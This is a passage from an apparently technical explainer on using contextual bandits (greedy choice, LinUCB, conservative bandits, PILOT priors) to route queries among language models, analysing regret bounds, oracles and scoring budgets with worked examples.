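Epsilon-greedy and SquareCB ignore how much evidence the router has, so at fixed settings they keep trying a model even after the evidence shows it is worse. LinUCB and Thompson sampling explore less as evidence accumulates, but they rely on the linear formula to determine how much is enough. A rule's settings matter at least as much as the choice of rule. When Bao and colleagues tried LinUCB, Thompson sampling and two variants in one router, the average Arena scores were within a point of each other.

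### The case for greedy choice

A greedy router always calls its favorite and keeps learning from the scores that the favorite earns. It is LinUCB with $\alpha=0$. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that it can learn as fast as algorithms that explore deliberately if the contexts vary enough. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, is that some positive $\lambda_0$ satisfies

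$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb E\big[xx^{\top}\,\mathbf 1\{x\cdot u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0\quad\text{for every vector } u$$

Each $u$ divides the queries into two halves. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much the queries in one half vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition therefore requires the queries in every half to vary in all directions.

With two models, the greedy router calls model 1 whenever $x\cdot(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2)$ is positive. Setting $u=\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2$ in the condition shows that both models receive at least a fixed share of queries, however wrong the estimates are. Each model's queries also vary enough to estimate all of its weights, so the estimates converge on the true values without deliberate exploration.

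In simulations by Bastani and colleagues with two arms and three context variables, the greedy algorithm had lower regret than an algorithm related to LinUCB, two versions of Thompson sampling and a method with forced random trials. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 datasets.

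Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, weakened the condition. In their setting, an opponent may choose the contexts, but small random noise then shifts each one. If all arms share one weight vector, the greedy algorithm needs no initial data. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives a stronger result, that the greedy algorithm nearly matches the best algorithm on each problem when the weight vector is drawn from a known distribution.

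Kannan and colleagues show that when each arm has its own weights, as each model does in most routers, the greedy algorithm needs some initial scores for each arm. The number needed does not grow with the length of the run. With too few, there are simple problems on which the algorithm has a fixed chance of losing reward at a steady rate forever. Their analysis also adds noise to each arm's context separately, whereas a router gives every model the same query embedding.

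### When one model leads almost everywhere

Routers often violate the assumptions of these proofs. The main theorem of Bastani and colleagues covers only two arms. With more arms, they guarantee success only with some probability, and their lower bound on that probability falls as the number of arms or the noise increases.

A constant in the context, such as the 1 that Taberner-Miller adds, also violates the condition. Let $u$ be −1 for the constant and 0 for everything else. Then $x\cdot u$ is −1 for every query, so one of the two halves is empty. An unscaled length feature also violates the condition because it is never negative. In simulations with a constant, the greedy algorithm did very poorly on average because on some problems it never recovered from a bad start.

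Covariate diversity also implies that each model is the best choice for a fair share of queries, but many pools have one model that is best for nearly all of them. In the earlier invented example with one mathematical feature $z$, the small model's expected reward was $0.80-0.10z$ and the large model's was $0.90-0.02z$. If the large model's constant were 0.96 instead of 0.90, it would be the better choice whenever $z$ is above −2. If $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that is about 98% of queries, and the large model's average lead across all queries is 0.16.

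Now give a greedy router the correct values for everything except the large model's constant.

| Starting estimate of the constant | Queries the router first sends to the large model |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 89% |
| 0.70 | 11% |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 11,000 |

If the router's estimate for the large model starts at 0.70, the router still calls that model on strongly mathematical queries. The scores are higher than it predicted, so the estimate rises and it calls the model more often. If the estimate starts at 0.50, the router would lose about 1,800 points of quality before it could expect its first score from the large model. LinUCB with $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=1$ would try the model on the first query, because the confidence width of an untried model here is at least 1. Varied queries can replace deliberate exploration only if the differences they create between models are about as large as the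 errors in the starting estimates.

If the router already favors the large model, exploring can improve quality only a little. The small model is better on 2% of queries, and only slightly, so finding every exception would add about 0.0007 per query, or 7 points over 10,000 queries. About 40 random trials of the small model would lose as much. These figures cover only quality, and a cheaper model may be worth trying for its price.

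One medical dataset in Bastani and colleagues' tests involves choosing among three dose levels of the blood thinner warfarin, where the high dose is right for very few patients. The greedy algorithm never prescribed the high dose, yet it had the lowest regret over the patients available. Bastani and colleagues expect the exploring algorithms to overtake it over a longer run, and expect it to do badly if mistakes on high-dose patients count for more. A greedy router could likewise neglect the only model that can handle some rare but important kind of query.

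Taberner-Miller tested six values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1. A router that started from earlier data did best with 0.01, the smallest value tested, so even less exploration might have done as well. The earlier data gave each model the weight of 1,164 observations, which makes the width for a typical query about √(26/1,164), or 0.15. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the starting bonus is about 0.0015, so the router is almost greedy. A router without earlier data did best with 0.05.

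This supports near-greedy choice only when the starting estimates are good. The earlier data came from the same benchmarks as the test queries, so trials could add little information. For a model added later without such data, the bonus may be too small for the router to call it even once, so Taberner-Miller forces some trials.

A cost penalty makes natural trials of an expensive model even rarer, because it counts against that model on every query. The router then collects few scores for the model and may be slow to detect any improvement in it.

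A service can test whether its queries vary enough for greedy selection to work. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts greedily. After $t_0$ rounds, it begins checking the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's evidence table in every round $t$, and if any falls below $\lambda_0t/4$, it switches to a method that explores. In simulations with a constant in the context, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs when the algorithms were given the distribution of the true weights, and in 139 when they were not. It had the lowest regret of all the methods in both cases.

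LinUCB routers already store the tables that this test requires. The number of initial rounds should be much larger than the number of arms times the length of the context. That product is 78 for Taberner-Miller's router and 4,240 for Bao and colleagues' router. The test also triggers when a model is never the best choice, because a good router sends it few queries. The operator must then decide whether to pay for more trials or drop the model.

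### Keeping close to a trusted baseline

Bastani et al. and Kannan et al. were partly concerned with medicine, where it may be unethical to give one patient a treatment that looks worse to benefit later patients. A poor answer from a chatbot usually does less harm, but the user normally does not know that the router was trying out a model.

*Conservative bandits* limit the total cost of such trials. They explore only while their total reward stays above a set fraction of what a trusted baseline would have earned. Bastani and colleagues point to work from 2016 by Wu and colleagues on bandits without context, which Kazerouni and colleagues extended to linear contextual bandits. For a router, the baseline $b$ would be the model that the service would use if it had no router. If the service will give up at most a share $\kappa$ of the baseline's reward, the rule for every round $t$ is

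$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbb E\big[r_{s,a_s}\big]\;\ge\;(1-\kappa)\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbb E\big[r_{s,b}\big]$$

Before each trial, the router adds the lowest reward the new answer could plausibly earn to a cautious estimate of its total reward so far. If the sum is below the floor, it calls the baseline instead.

If the baseline is Mistral, with an average score of 0.923, and $\kappa=1\%$, the floor is about 0.914 per query, so each answer from Mistral adds about 0.0092 to the surplus. A trial of an unknown model could score 0 and reduce the surplus by 0.914, so the router needs 99 answers from Mistral before its first trial. If earlier data show that the new model will average at least 0.70, a trial reduces the surplus by at most 0.214 on average, and the router can run one for about every 23 answers from Mistral. Trials that beat Mistral add to the surplus, so the router can then explore more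 often.

Taberner-Miller's router averaged 0.890 under the cost limit of $0.00066 per query, which would have put it below this floor. The 2026 work on chance-constrained personalized routing also sets a floor on quality, but as a required level instead of a share of a baseline's total.

A conservative rule protects only the total reward, so a router with enough surplus may still give a user a useless answer. The rule also works only with positive rewards. At a cost weight of $\rho=100$, Gemini's average reward is −0.568, and 99% of that is −0.562, which is higher, so a router with Gemini as its baseline would break the rule by calling Gemini every time. The floor should therefore apply to quality before the cost penalty.

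The rule also requires an estimate of the reward the baseline would have received on queries that went to other models. If the router has sent the baseline mostly easy queries, it can correct the estimate only to the extent that its context distinguishes easy queries from hard ones. A service could check the estimate by sending a small random share of its traffic to the baseline.

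## Regret: what the bounds promise and how many queries they need

A router that explores gives some users worse answers while it learns. Cumulative regret, $R(T)$, is the sum of this loss over $T$ queries, where the loss on each query is the expected reward of the best model for that context minus the expected reward of the model the router chose.

Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per query, $R(T)/T$, shrinks towards zero as the number of queries $T$ grows. Suppose a router has lost 500 points after 10,000 queries, or 0.05 per query. If its regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, it will have lost 5,000 points after a million queries, or 0.005 per query. If its regret grows linearly, it will have lost 50,000 points, still 0.05 per query. The router in the last section's example, which abandoned the better model after one unlucky trial, has linear regret of 0.2 per query.

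### Two oracles

This definition compares the router with the model that has the highest expected reward. Researchers who replay recorded answers often compare the router instead with the model that happened to score best on each query. The two comparisons give different results because a language model's answers are partly random, so a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

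Suppose two models each answer a certain question correctly half the time, independently of each other. No router can average more than 0.5 on it. But at least one of the two recorded answers is correct 75% of the time, so the hindsight oracle averages 0.75. Even a perfect router would therefore appear to lose 0.25 per query on average, and its measured regret would grow linearly with the number of such queries.

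Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two yardsticks. If model $a$ answers a query correctly with probability $p_a$, the best that one call can achieve is $\max_a p_a$, while the chance that at least one model is correct is

$$U=1-\prod_a(1-p_a)$$

if the models' errors are independent. Chen compared the two using 30 recorded answers from each of 11 open models to every question. The hindsight figure was higher by 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 3.5 on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Luck matters only where no model is reliable, which was 13 of the 500 GSM8K questions, 113 of the 500 MATH-500 questions and 73 of the 198 GPQA questions. The models ran at a low randomness setting, so more varied answers would probably widen the gap.

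*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 21 models and ten answers per model to each question. The gap between the two yardsticks averaged 2.9 points but reached 17.6 on BigCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the paper's 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Model with the highest expected score on each question | At least one correct answer among the 21 models |
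|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 49.1 | 66.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.8 | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | 70.5 | 86.4 | 90.8 |
| Average of all 16 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 |

On BigCodeBench, more than half of the hindsight oracle's lead over the best single model comes from luck. The third column also needed a correction because Fowler and colleagues estimated each model's expected score from ten answers, and the model with the highest of 21 noisy averages is often one that was lucky in those ten. Before the correction, the BigCodeBench figure was 53.6. The error grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of answers per model. RouterBench stores one answer per model for each query, so researchers cannot use it to separate the two oracles.

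Even the corrected oracle uses information that a router cannot get from the query. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cites average scores from an existing benchmark: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for the hindsight oracle. The router closed a sixth of the gap between the best single model and that oracle. It closed about three quarters of the gap to an oracle that picks one model for each test set, which scored 73.1. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and many of them reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data, larger encoders and fine-tuning brought only modest gains. The paper attributes this to routers learning each model's general strengths but being unable to tell which model will solve a particular hard query.

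The theorems define regret relative to the best choice possible from the context alone, since a model's expected reward is an average over all queries with the same context. This baseline is weaker than both oracles, so a router can reduce its regret to zero and still perform far worse than either.

### The linear bound

For $K$ models and a context of $d$ numbers, Sridhar and colleagues give the standard bound as

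$$R(T)=O\!\left(\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}\right)$$

It assumes that each model's expected reward is a linear function of the context, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the pool of models stays the same, and that a score arrives after every query.

A simple case shows where $dK$ comes from. Suppose queries fall into $d$ unrelated types and the context only marks the type. The router then has to estimate $dK$ averages, one for each model on each type. If it spreads its $T$ scores evenly and the noise in a score is about 1, each average uses $T/(dK)$ scores and has an error of about $\sqrt{dK/T}$. The router can lose about that much per query by choosing wrongly, or about $\sqrt{dKT}$ in total. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because what it learns about one type is useless for the others.

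Real embeddings overlap, so the proof for LinUCB works with the *width* from the last section, $\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$, which measures how uncertain the router is about model $a$ on query $x$:

1. With high probability, every expected reward is within $\beta$ times the width of its estimate, for some number $\beta$, in every round.
2. LinUCB calls the model with the highest estimate plus $\beta$ times its width. That total is at least as high as the best model's total, which is at least as high as the best model's true expected reward. The chosen model can therefore lose at most $2\beta$ times its own width.
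3. Every call narrows the width for similar queries. After $n$ calls on identical queries, it is about $1/\sqrt n$. Over all rounds, the squared widths of the chosen models add up to at most about $2dK\log(T/d)$.
4. If $T$ numbers have squares that add up to $S$, the numbers themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{TS}$. The total loss is therefore at most about $2\beta\sqrt{2dKT\log(T/d)}$.

This argument does not depend on the number of possible queries, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out. So a router can have a guarantee even if it never sees the same query twice.

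However, $\beta$ grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, so LinUCB's proven regret is of order $d\sqrt{KT}$, a factor of $\sqrt d$ worse than the standard bound. The extra factor arises because LinUCB's earlier scores influenced which scores it collected later, so the scores are not independent. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes a variant, SupLinUCB, that avoids this factor by sorting past scores into separate sets to keep them independent, but presents it as a theoretical tool. SquareCB, by Foster and Rakhlin, also achieves the better rate and is practical to run.

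The routers in the experiments explore far less than the proof requires. The formula for $\beta$ in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, by Wei and colleagues, gives about 17 for a router with 26 context numbers and 31,000 queries, if contexts have length at most 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 are less noisy than the formula assumes and would allow about half that. Bao and colleagues set the corresponding multiplier to 1, and Taberner-Miller found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. The guarantee does not cover routers with these settings.

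### From the bound to a number of queries

Dividing the bound by $T$ gives an average loss of about $\sqrt{dK/T}$ per query. To bring this down to $\epsilon$, the router needs $T=dK/\epsilon^2$ queries. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Average loss per query | 26 numbers, 3 models (Taberner-Miller) | 424 numbers, 10 models (Bao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7,800 | 424,000 |
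| 0.05 | 31,200 | 1.7 million |
| 0.01 | 780,000 | 42 million |

A service with 1,000 queries an hour would reach an average loss of 0.05 in 31 hours with the small router and in 71 days with the large one. Including the logarithm raises the number of queries needed about tenfold, to roughly 290,000 (12 days) for the small router and 18 million (two years) for the large one.

An average loss of 0.05 is also a modest target. In Taberner-Miller's pool, always calling Gemini loses only about 0.031 per query relative to the hindsight oracle and requires no learning. Even without the logarithm, the small router would need about 81,000 queries before the bound guaranteed an average loss that low.

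The number of queries needed is proportional to $dK$, so a service can reduce it by using a shorter context vector or letting models share weights. Predicting scores for models the router did not call or using estimates from earlier data can also help.

### Why the worst case is rarely the actual case

The bound has to hold for the hardest problem that fits its assumptions. Consider one type of query, two models and 10,000 queries. If the models' expected rewards differ by $g$, the router needs about $1/g^2$ trials to tell them apart, and each trial of the weaker model loses $g$. With a gap of 0.1, about 100 trials are enough, and the router loses about 10 points. With a gap of 0.001, 10,000 queries are too few to tell which model is better, but choosing the weaker one every time loses only 10 points. The worst gap is 0.01, where telling the models apart would take all 10,000 queries and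 the loss can reach 100 points.

The proofs of the lower bounds use gaps between models that shrink as the number of queries, $T$, grows. According to *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026), the standard hard example gives every weight a size of $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.006 for 31,200 queries. The differences between real models do not shrink as a service gets more traffic.

If near-ties are rare, regret can grow much more slowly. The usual *margin condition* is that the two best models are within $h$ of each other on a share of queries at most proportional to $h$. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) cites a bound of order $d^3\log T$ under this condition. This bound is too large to be useful at the scale of most services. For Taberner-Miller's router, $d = 26$, so $d^3$ is 17,576. Ignoring constants, the bound falls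 below $\sqrt{dKT}$ only after about 1.8 billion queries.

Measured regret is well below the worst case. When Taberner-Miller's router started without earlier data, its regret averaged about 0.038 per question over 1,328 test questions, while the worst-case rate $\sqrt{dK/T}$ is 0.24. Even a poor router has low regret when the models in its pool perform almost equally well on most queries.

### Rewards that are not linear in the context

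More queries correct errors that come from too little data, but not errors that come from a wrong formula. In an invented example, a context feature $z$ is −1 for short queries, 0 for medium ones and 1 for long ones, and the three lengths are equally common. The large model always earns 0.90. The small model earns 0.95 on medium queries but only 0.50 on short and long ones. The best straight line for the small model is flat at 0.65, so a linear router that has learned this line never calls the small model. It loses 0.05 on a third of its queries, or about 1,700 points per 100,000 queries, and more data does not reduce this loss.

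Adding $z^2$ to the context would solve this problem, because $0.95-0.45z^2$ is linear in the two features. But a longer context requires more queries.

Theorists describe such errors by a number $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between any expected reward and the best linear formula. Foster and Rakhlin proved that SquareCB's regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{dKT}+\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$$

up to logarithms. The first term becomes negligible per query as traffic grows, but the second adds up to $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ to every query. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, that is about 0.035 for three models and 0.063 for ten. In Taberner-Miller's pool, a loss of 0.035 would wipe out everything the oracle gains over Gemini. A better algorithm cannot remove this loss in general. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) includes a proof that, for some problems with three or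 more arms, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of queries. The operator at least does not need to know $\varepsilon$ in advance, because *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a method that adjusts to it.

A wrong formula does no harm if it still ranks the best model first. If the small model earned 0.85 on medium queries instead of 0.95, the best straight line would still be wrong by more than 0.2 there, but the large model would be the right choice for every query. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) proves that, under such conditions, the regret of LinUCB and epsilon-greedy still grows only as $\sqrt T$.

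It is unclear how linear routing rewards are. Wei and colleagues call the linear model realistic because reward models, which score answers for training, also apply a linear formula to an embedding. But a reward model normally uses both the prompt and the answer, while a router has only the prompt. In *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), LinUCB learned fastest on linear synthetic rewards, but its regret grew linearly on one set of strongly non-linear rewards.

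Sridhar and colleagues compared LinUCB with NeuralUCB on three recorded routing datasets, each at low, medium and high weights on cost. LinUCB earned a higher average reward in eight of the nine comparisons. The neural network may have needed more data, but LinUCB still led in six of the nine when both algorithms received every model's score on every query. Those complete scores raised LinUCB's average reward by 0.04 to 0.08, which is how much it lost on these datasets under bandit feedback, where it received only the chosen model's score.

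### When only some answers get scores

The bounds above assume that every query gets a score, but a service may be able to afford only a few scores. If 5% of answers are scored, the small router needs 624,000 queries to get its 31,200 scores. Wei and colleagues study the case where people or an LLM judge can score at most $m$ of $T$ queries, and the service chooses which ones.

Their router doesn't have to score the query it has just answered. It can go back to any earlier query that has no score yet and pick the most informative one. In the bandit version, the procedure is as follows:

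1. The router chooses a model by the LinUCB rule, stores the query and the answer, and counts how often it has called each model.
2. When a model has answered $T/m$ queries since its last score, the router looks through all of that model's unscored queries.
3. It picks the query $x$ that increases the determinant of the model's evidence table $A_a$ the most, has the stored answer scored, and updates the model's weights.

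The determinant is multiplied by $1+x^\top A_a^{-1}x$, which is 1 plus the squared width, so the router picks the query it is least certain about. In the last section's example, model 2 had the evidence table diag(50, 2), from many arithmetic queries and almost no law queries. A pure arithmetic query would raise the determinant by 2%, the mixed query (0.6, 0.8) by 33%, and a pure law query by 50%, so the router would have the law answer scored.

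Without this rule, if only arithmetic queries happen to arrive when a score is due, the router never learns how well the models answer legal queries. In the worst case, its regret grows linearly with the number of queries.

Wei and colleagues also analyze a full-information version, in which each of the $m$ scorings covers the answers of all $K$ models to one query. All models then share one evidence table, and the router needs no bonus for uncertainty. It simply calls the model with the highest estimate. Up to logarithms, the bounds are

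$$\frac{dT}{\sqrt m}\ \text{ with full information},\qquad dT\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}\ \text{ with bandit feedback}$$

The bounds hold because the router gets a score for the most uncertain query the model has answered since its last update, so one score can account for all $T/m$ queries in between. This multiplies the usual regret by $\sqrt{T/m}$. If $m=T$, the bandit bound is LinUCB's usual $d\sqrt{KT}$.

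With a fixed number of scores, regret grows linearly with traffic because the router stops learning when the scores run out. The average loss depends on $m$, and halving that loss requires four times as many scores. Some answers cost more to judge than others. An extension of the algorithm scores each model at intervals proportional to the price of judging its answers, and the sum of those prices replaces $K$ in the bound.

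Wei and colleagues also state lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat on every problem: $T\sqrt d/(8e^4\sqrt m)$ with full information and $TK/(8e^4\sqrt m)$ with bandit feedback. The proofs don't fully support these bounds. In the full-information example, every model's weights differ from the ideal ones in at most two places, so no choice can lose more than $4/\sqrt{m(d+1)}$ per query. That limit falls as $d$ grows while the stated bound rises, and beyond about 1,750 features the two contradict each other. The argument from unrelated query types gives lower bounds of order $T\sqrt{d/m}$ and $T\sqrt{dK/m}$ without this problem. Compared with these bounds, both algorithms are within a factor of $\sqrt d$ of the best possible.

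Wei and colleagues tested the algorithms on Nectar with six models, 40 context numbers and 60,000 queries. Whenever a score is due, the comparison router gets one for the current query. The table gives cumulative regret, averaged over five runs.

| Scorings | Bandit, goes back | Bandit, current query only | Full information, goes back | Full information, current query only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
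| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 | 673 | 632 |
| 2,000 | 3,084 | 3,580 | 441 | 408 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 | 214 | 219 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 2,538 | 128 | 129 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 | 74 | 76 |

With bandit feedback, going back to score earlier answers reduced regret by 5% at the smallest budget and by about a quarter at the three largest. The search took less than a millisecond per query in a simulation of 10,000 queries. The service must store its unscored answers and have a judge who can assess them later. Users' ratings won't work for this, because few people will return to rate last week's answer.

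With full information, going back was slightly worse at the two smallest budgets and made almost no difference at the others. This is probably because the most uncertain queries are unusual, so scores on them help little with ordinary traffic. In the bandit setting, each model has its own gaps in its scores, and filling them helps more.

With 20,000 scores, the bandit router lost 1,568 points, or 0.026 per query. The upper bound without its logarithm is $40\sqrt{6/20{,}000}$, or about 0.69 per query, and with the logarithm it exceeds 1, the largest loss the assumptions allow. The stated lower bound is 0.0001 per query. The bounds are therefore almost no help in predicting how large the regret will be at this scale.

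The theory also only roughly predicts how regret falls with more scores. With twenty times as many scores, regret should fall by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. In the experiment, it fell by a factor of 2.3 for the bandit router and 9 for the full-information router. One would expect the faster fall when near-ties are rare, because better estimates then make mistakes both less frequent and smaller.

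These results probably overstate the algorithms' performance. Wei and colleagues generated each model's weights by fitting a linear formula to GPT-4's choices of the best answer, so the rewards seem to be linear by construction. They also do not report the regret of a baseline that always calls one model. GPT-4-0613 won 32% of the comparisons on Nectar, and without that baseline readers cannot tell whether the router learned anything more useful than to prefer GPT-4-0613.

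The clearest difference in the table is between scoring every model's answer and scoring only the chosen model's. Scoring all six models on 1,000 queries took 6,000 scores and led to a regret of 632 to 673. Scoring 20,000 answers from the models the router had chosen led to more than twice that regret. Full scoring means paying for 5,000 extra answers, but no user has to receive a poor answer for the router to learn that a model is weak. A service that can afford complete scores on a small sample of queries should therefore collect them before it relies on feedback from live traffic.

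## Starting from earlier data

With no scores, a LinUCB router predicts zero reward for every model and gives each the same uncertainty bonus, so its first choices are random. It has to try every model on real queries, and it needs roughly one score per weight before its estimates are of much use. That is 78 scores for Taberner-Miller's router and 4,240 for Bao and colleagues' router. If a random choice lowers quality by 0.2 points per query, these first trials lose a total of about 16 points in the smaller router and 850 in the larger one.

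Earlier data therefore helps some services more than others. Taberner-Miller ran the same router with and without starting estimates over a range of cost ceilings, and its average quality was 0.9221 with them and 0.9200 without. The estimates could help only a little because the context was short and two of the three models were almost equally good.

A service can turn earlier data into starting weights, score every model on a sample of queries, or train a predictor to estimate the scores missing from live traffic.

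### Starting weights from human preferences

PILOT, the router by Panda and colleagues, starts from votes on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMSYS Arena. The researchers kept only the comparisons between models that also appear in RouterBench, and learned from them in two steps:

1. They trained the linear map that places queries in the shared space. The training pulls each query towards queries on which the same model won, and pushes it away from queries on which a cheaper model won.
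2. They froze the map and fitted a vector $\theta_a$ for each model, so that the preferred model would have the larger cosine with the query. The predicted chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\cos(\theta_i,\psi(q)))}{\exp(\cos(\theta_i,\psi(q)))+\exp(\cos(\theta_j,\psi(q)))}$$

On 500 comparisons left out of training, this method picked the winner 65.0% of the time. RouteLLM, an offline router that also learns from preferences, did so 63.6% of the time, a difference of seven comparisons.

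LinUCB then starts from the fitted vectors:

$$A_a=\lambda_a I,\qquad b_a=\lambda_a\theta_a^{\text{pref}}$$

Before any real score arrives, the estimate $A_a^{-1}b_a$ equals $\theta_a^{\text{pref}}$. Ordinary LinUCB starts with $b_a=0$, so ridge regression shrinks its weights towards zero, whereas PILOT shrinks them towards $\theta_a^{\text{pref}}$. The parameter $\lambda_a$ sets how strongly.

Preferences show which model is better, but LinUCB also needs to know how much reward each model earns. Adding 0.3 to both cosines doesn't change the predicted winner or its chance of winning, so the vectors can rank the models correctly and still put every reward too low or too high. If the prior predicts 0.2 for every model and they actually earn about 0.6, the first model that the router calls will soon look better than the untried ones, even if it isn't the best. Only the uncertainty bonus can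 then make the router try the others.

### When a prior helps

Panda and colleagues prove a regret bound for OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB that is easier to analyze. With high probability,

$$R(T)\le 4\sqrt{Td\log\!\Big(\lambda+\frac{T}{d}\Big)}\;\Bigg(\sqrt{\lambda}\,S+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta}+d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)}\Bigg)$$

Here $d$ is the total number of weights, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the scores, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $S$ is the distance from the starting point to the true weights $\theta^*$, which is $\|\theta^*\|$ for a router that starts at zero and $\|\theta^*-\theta^{\text{pref}}\|$ for one that starts from the prior. Nothing else in the bound changes, so the prior lowers it exactly when $\theta^{\text{pref}}$ is closer to $\theta^*$ than zero is.

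Ridge regression treats the starting point as evidence, so a starting point far from the true values pulls the estimates away from them. The router has to widen its range of plausible rewards to allow for this, and it then needs more trials.

Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), which are at a distance of 1 from zero. A prior of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.32 from the truth and helps. A prior of (1.3, 1.5) points in nearly the right direction but is too long, so it is 0.99 from the truth and hardly helps. A prior of (−0.2, 0.1) is 1.06 from the truth and makes the bound worse.

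The size of the effect depends on $\lambda$. The table gives the factor in large brackets for an invented router with 78 weights and 31,200 queries, where $\sigma=1$, $\delta=5\%$ and the true weights are a distance of 1.5 from zero.

| Strength of the pull | Prior exactly right | Start at zero | Prior twice as far off as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| λ = 100 | 11.5 | 26.5 | 41.5 |

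With a weak pull, even a perfect prior lowers the bound by only 6%. A strong pull halves the bound if the prior is perfect and nearly doubles it if the prior is bad. The regret still grows only as $\sqrt T$ in every case, so a bad prior delays learning but doesn't prevent it. However, the proof requires a known limit on how wrong the prior is. If that limit is set too low, the router's range of plausible rewards may miss the true reward, and the guarantee no longer holds.

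PILOT's prior is weak. Panda and colleagues set $\lambda_a$ to 1 divided by the model's accuracy in pretraining, so an accuracy of 65% gives about 1.5. (If accuracy here means how well pretraining predicted people's choices, the rule gives more weight to the vectors that fitted worse, which seems backwards.) They chose the exploration setting $\alpha$ from values between 1 and 10. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda_a=1.5$, an untried model has a bonus of 0.82, which falls to 0.63 for the same query after one call. A lead of less than 0.18 in the prior therefore lasts for one call.

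### What PILOT's prior contributed

In 2025, Panda and colleagues' PILOT reached 93% of GPT-4's performance at 25% of its cost on RouterBench's older models. On the MMLU questions alone, it reached 86% at 27% of the cost.

The first result is better than a router could achieve without reading the query. Sridhar and colleagues report that GPT-4 has an average quality of 0.781 on RouterBench and costs $0.0032 per query, while Yi-34B has an average quality of 0.647 and costs $0.00018. A random mix that sends about a fifth of queries to GPT-4 and the rest to Yi-34B would also cost 25% as much as GPT-4, but would reach 86% of its performance.

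It is less clear how much of PILOT's performance comes from the prior. The next table shows PILOT's average score on the test queries at four total budgets, all under the same cost policy.

| Budget | Prior alone | Prior plus 10% of the learning queries | PILOT after all learning queries | LinUCB without a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| $1.50 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
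| $2.00 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| $3.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The prior alone is a poor router. Calling Yi for all of the roughly 3,200 test queries would cost about 60 cents and score 0.647, while choosing models at random would cost $2.70 and score about 0.52. The prior may do poorly partly because Chatbot Arena records which answers people like, while most of RouterBench tests whether an answer is correct.

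After about 3,200 learning queries, PILOT, the router with the prior, came within 0.03 of the score LinUCB reached after ten times as many. The table omits LinUCB's score after 3,200 queries, so it doesn't show how much the prior helped. On the 1,000 queries that Panda and colleagues used for tuning, where a prior should help most, it made no difference. PILOT scored 0.641 and LinUCB 0.640 with $\alpha=1$, and LinUCB was slightly ahead at every higher value of $\alpha$.

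The starting vectors also probably don't explain PILOT's lead over LinUCB after all 32,000 learning queries, because real scores should have outweighed such a weak prior long before then. The learned map is a more likely cause, if LinUCB used the original embeddings. The scores in this table are lower than those in PILOT's comparison with a fixed cost penalty (0.63 against 0.724 at a budget of $1), and the researchers do not explain why.

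On pools of two models, PILOT did about as well as HybridLLM, and sometimes better. HybridLLM is an offline router that learns from both models' answers to every training query.

### How strongly to trust old scores

Taberner-Miller fits the prior on old scores for the same models and shrinks it to a chosen weight:

$$A_a=s\,A_a^{\text{old}}+\lambda_0 I,\qquad b_a=s\,b_a^{\text{old}}+\lambda_0\hat\theta_a^{\text{old}},\qquad s=\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{A_a^{\text{old}}[d,d]}$$

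The last diagonal entry of $A_a^{\text{old}}$ is the number of old scores, because the last number in every context is the constant 1. With about 8,370 old scores per model and $n_{\text{eff}}=1{,}164$, each old score has 0.14 times the weight of a new one. This prior has less uncertainty for kinds of queries that appeared often in the old data, whereas PILOT's prior has the same uncertainty for every kind.

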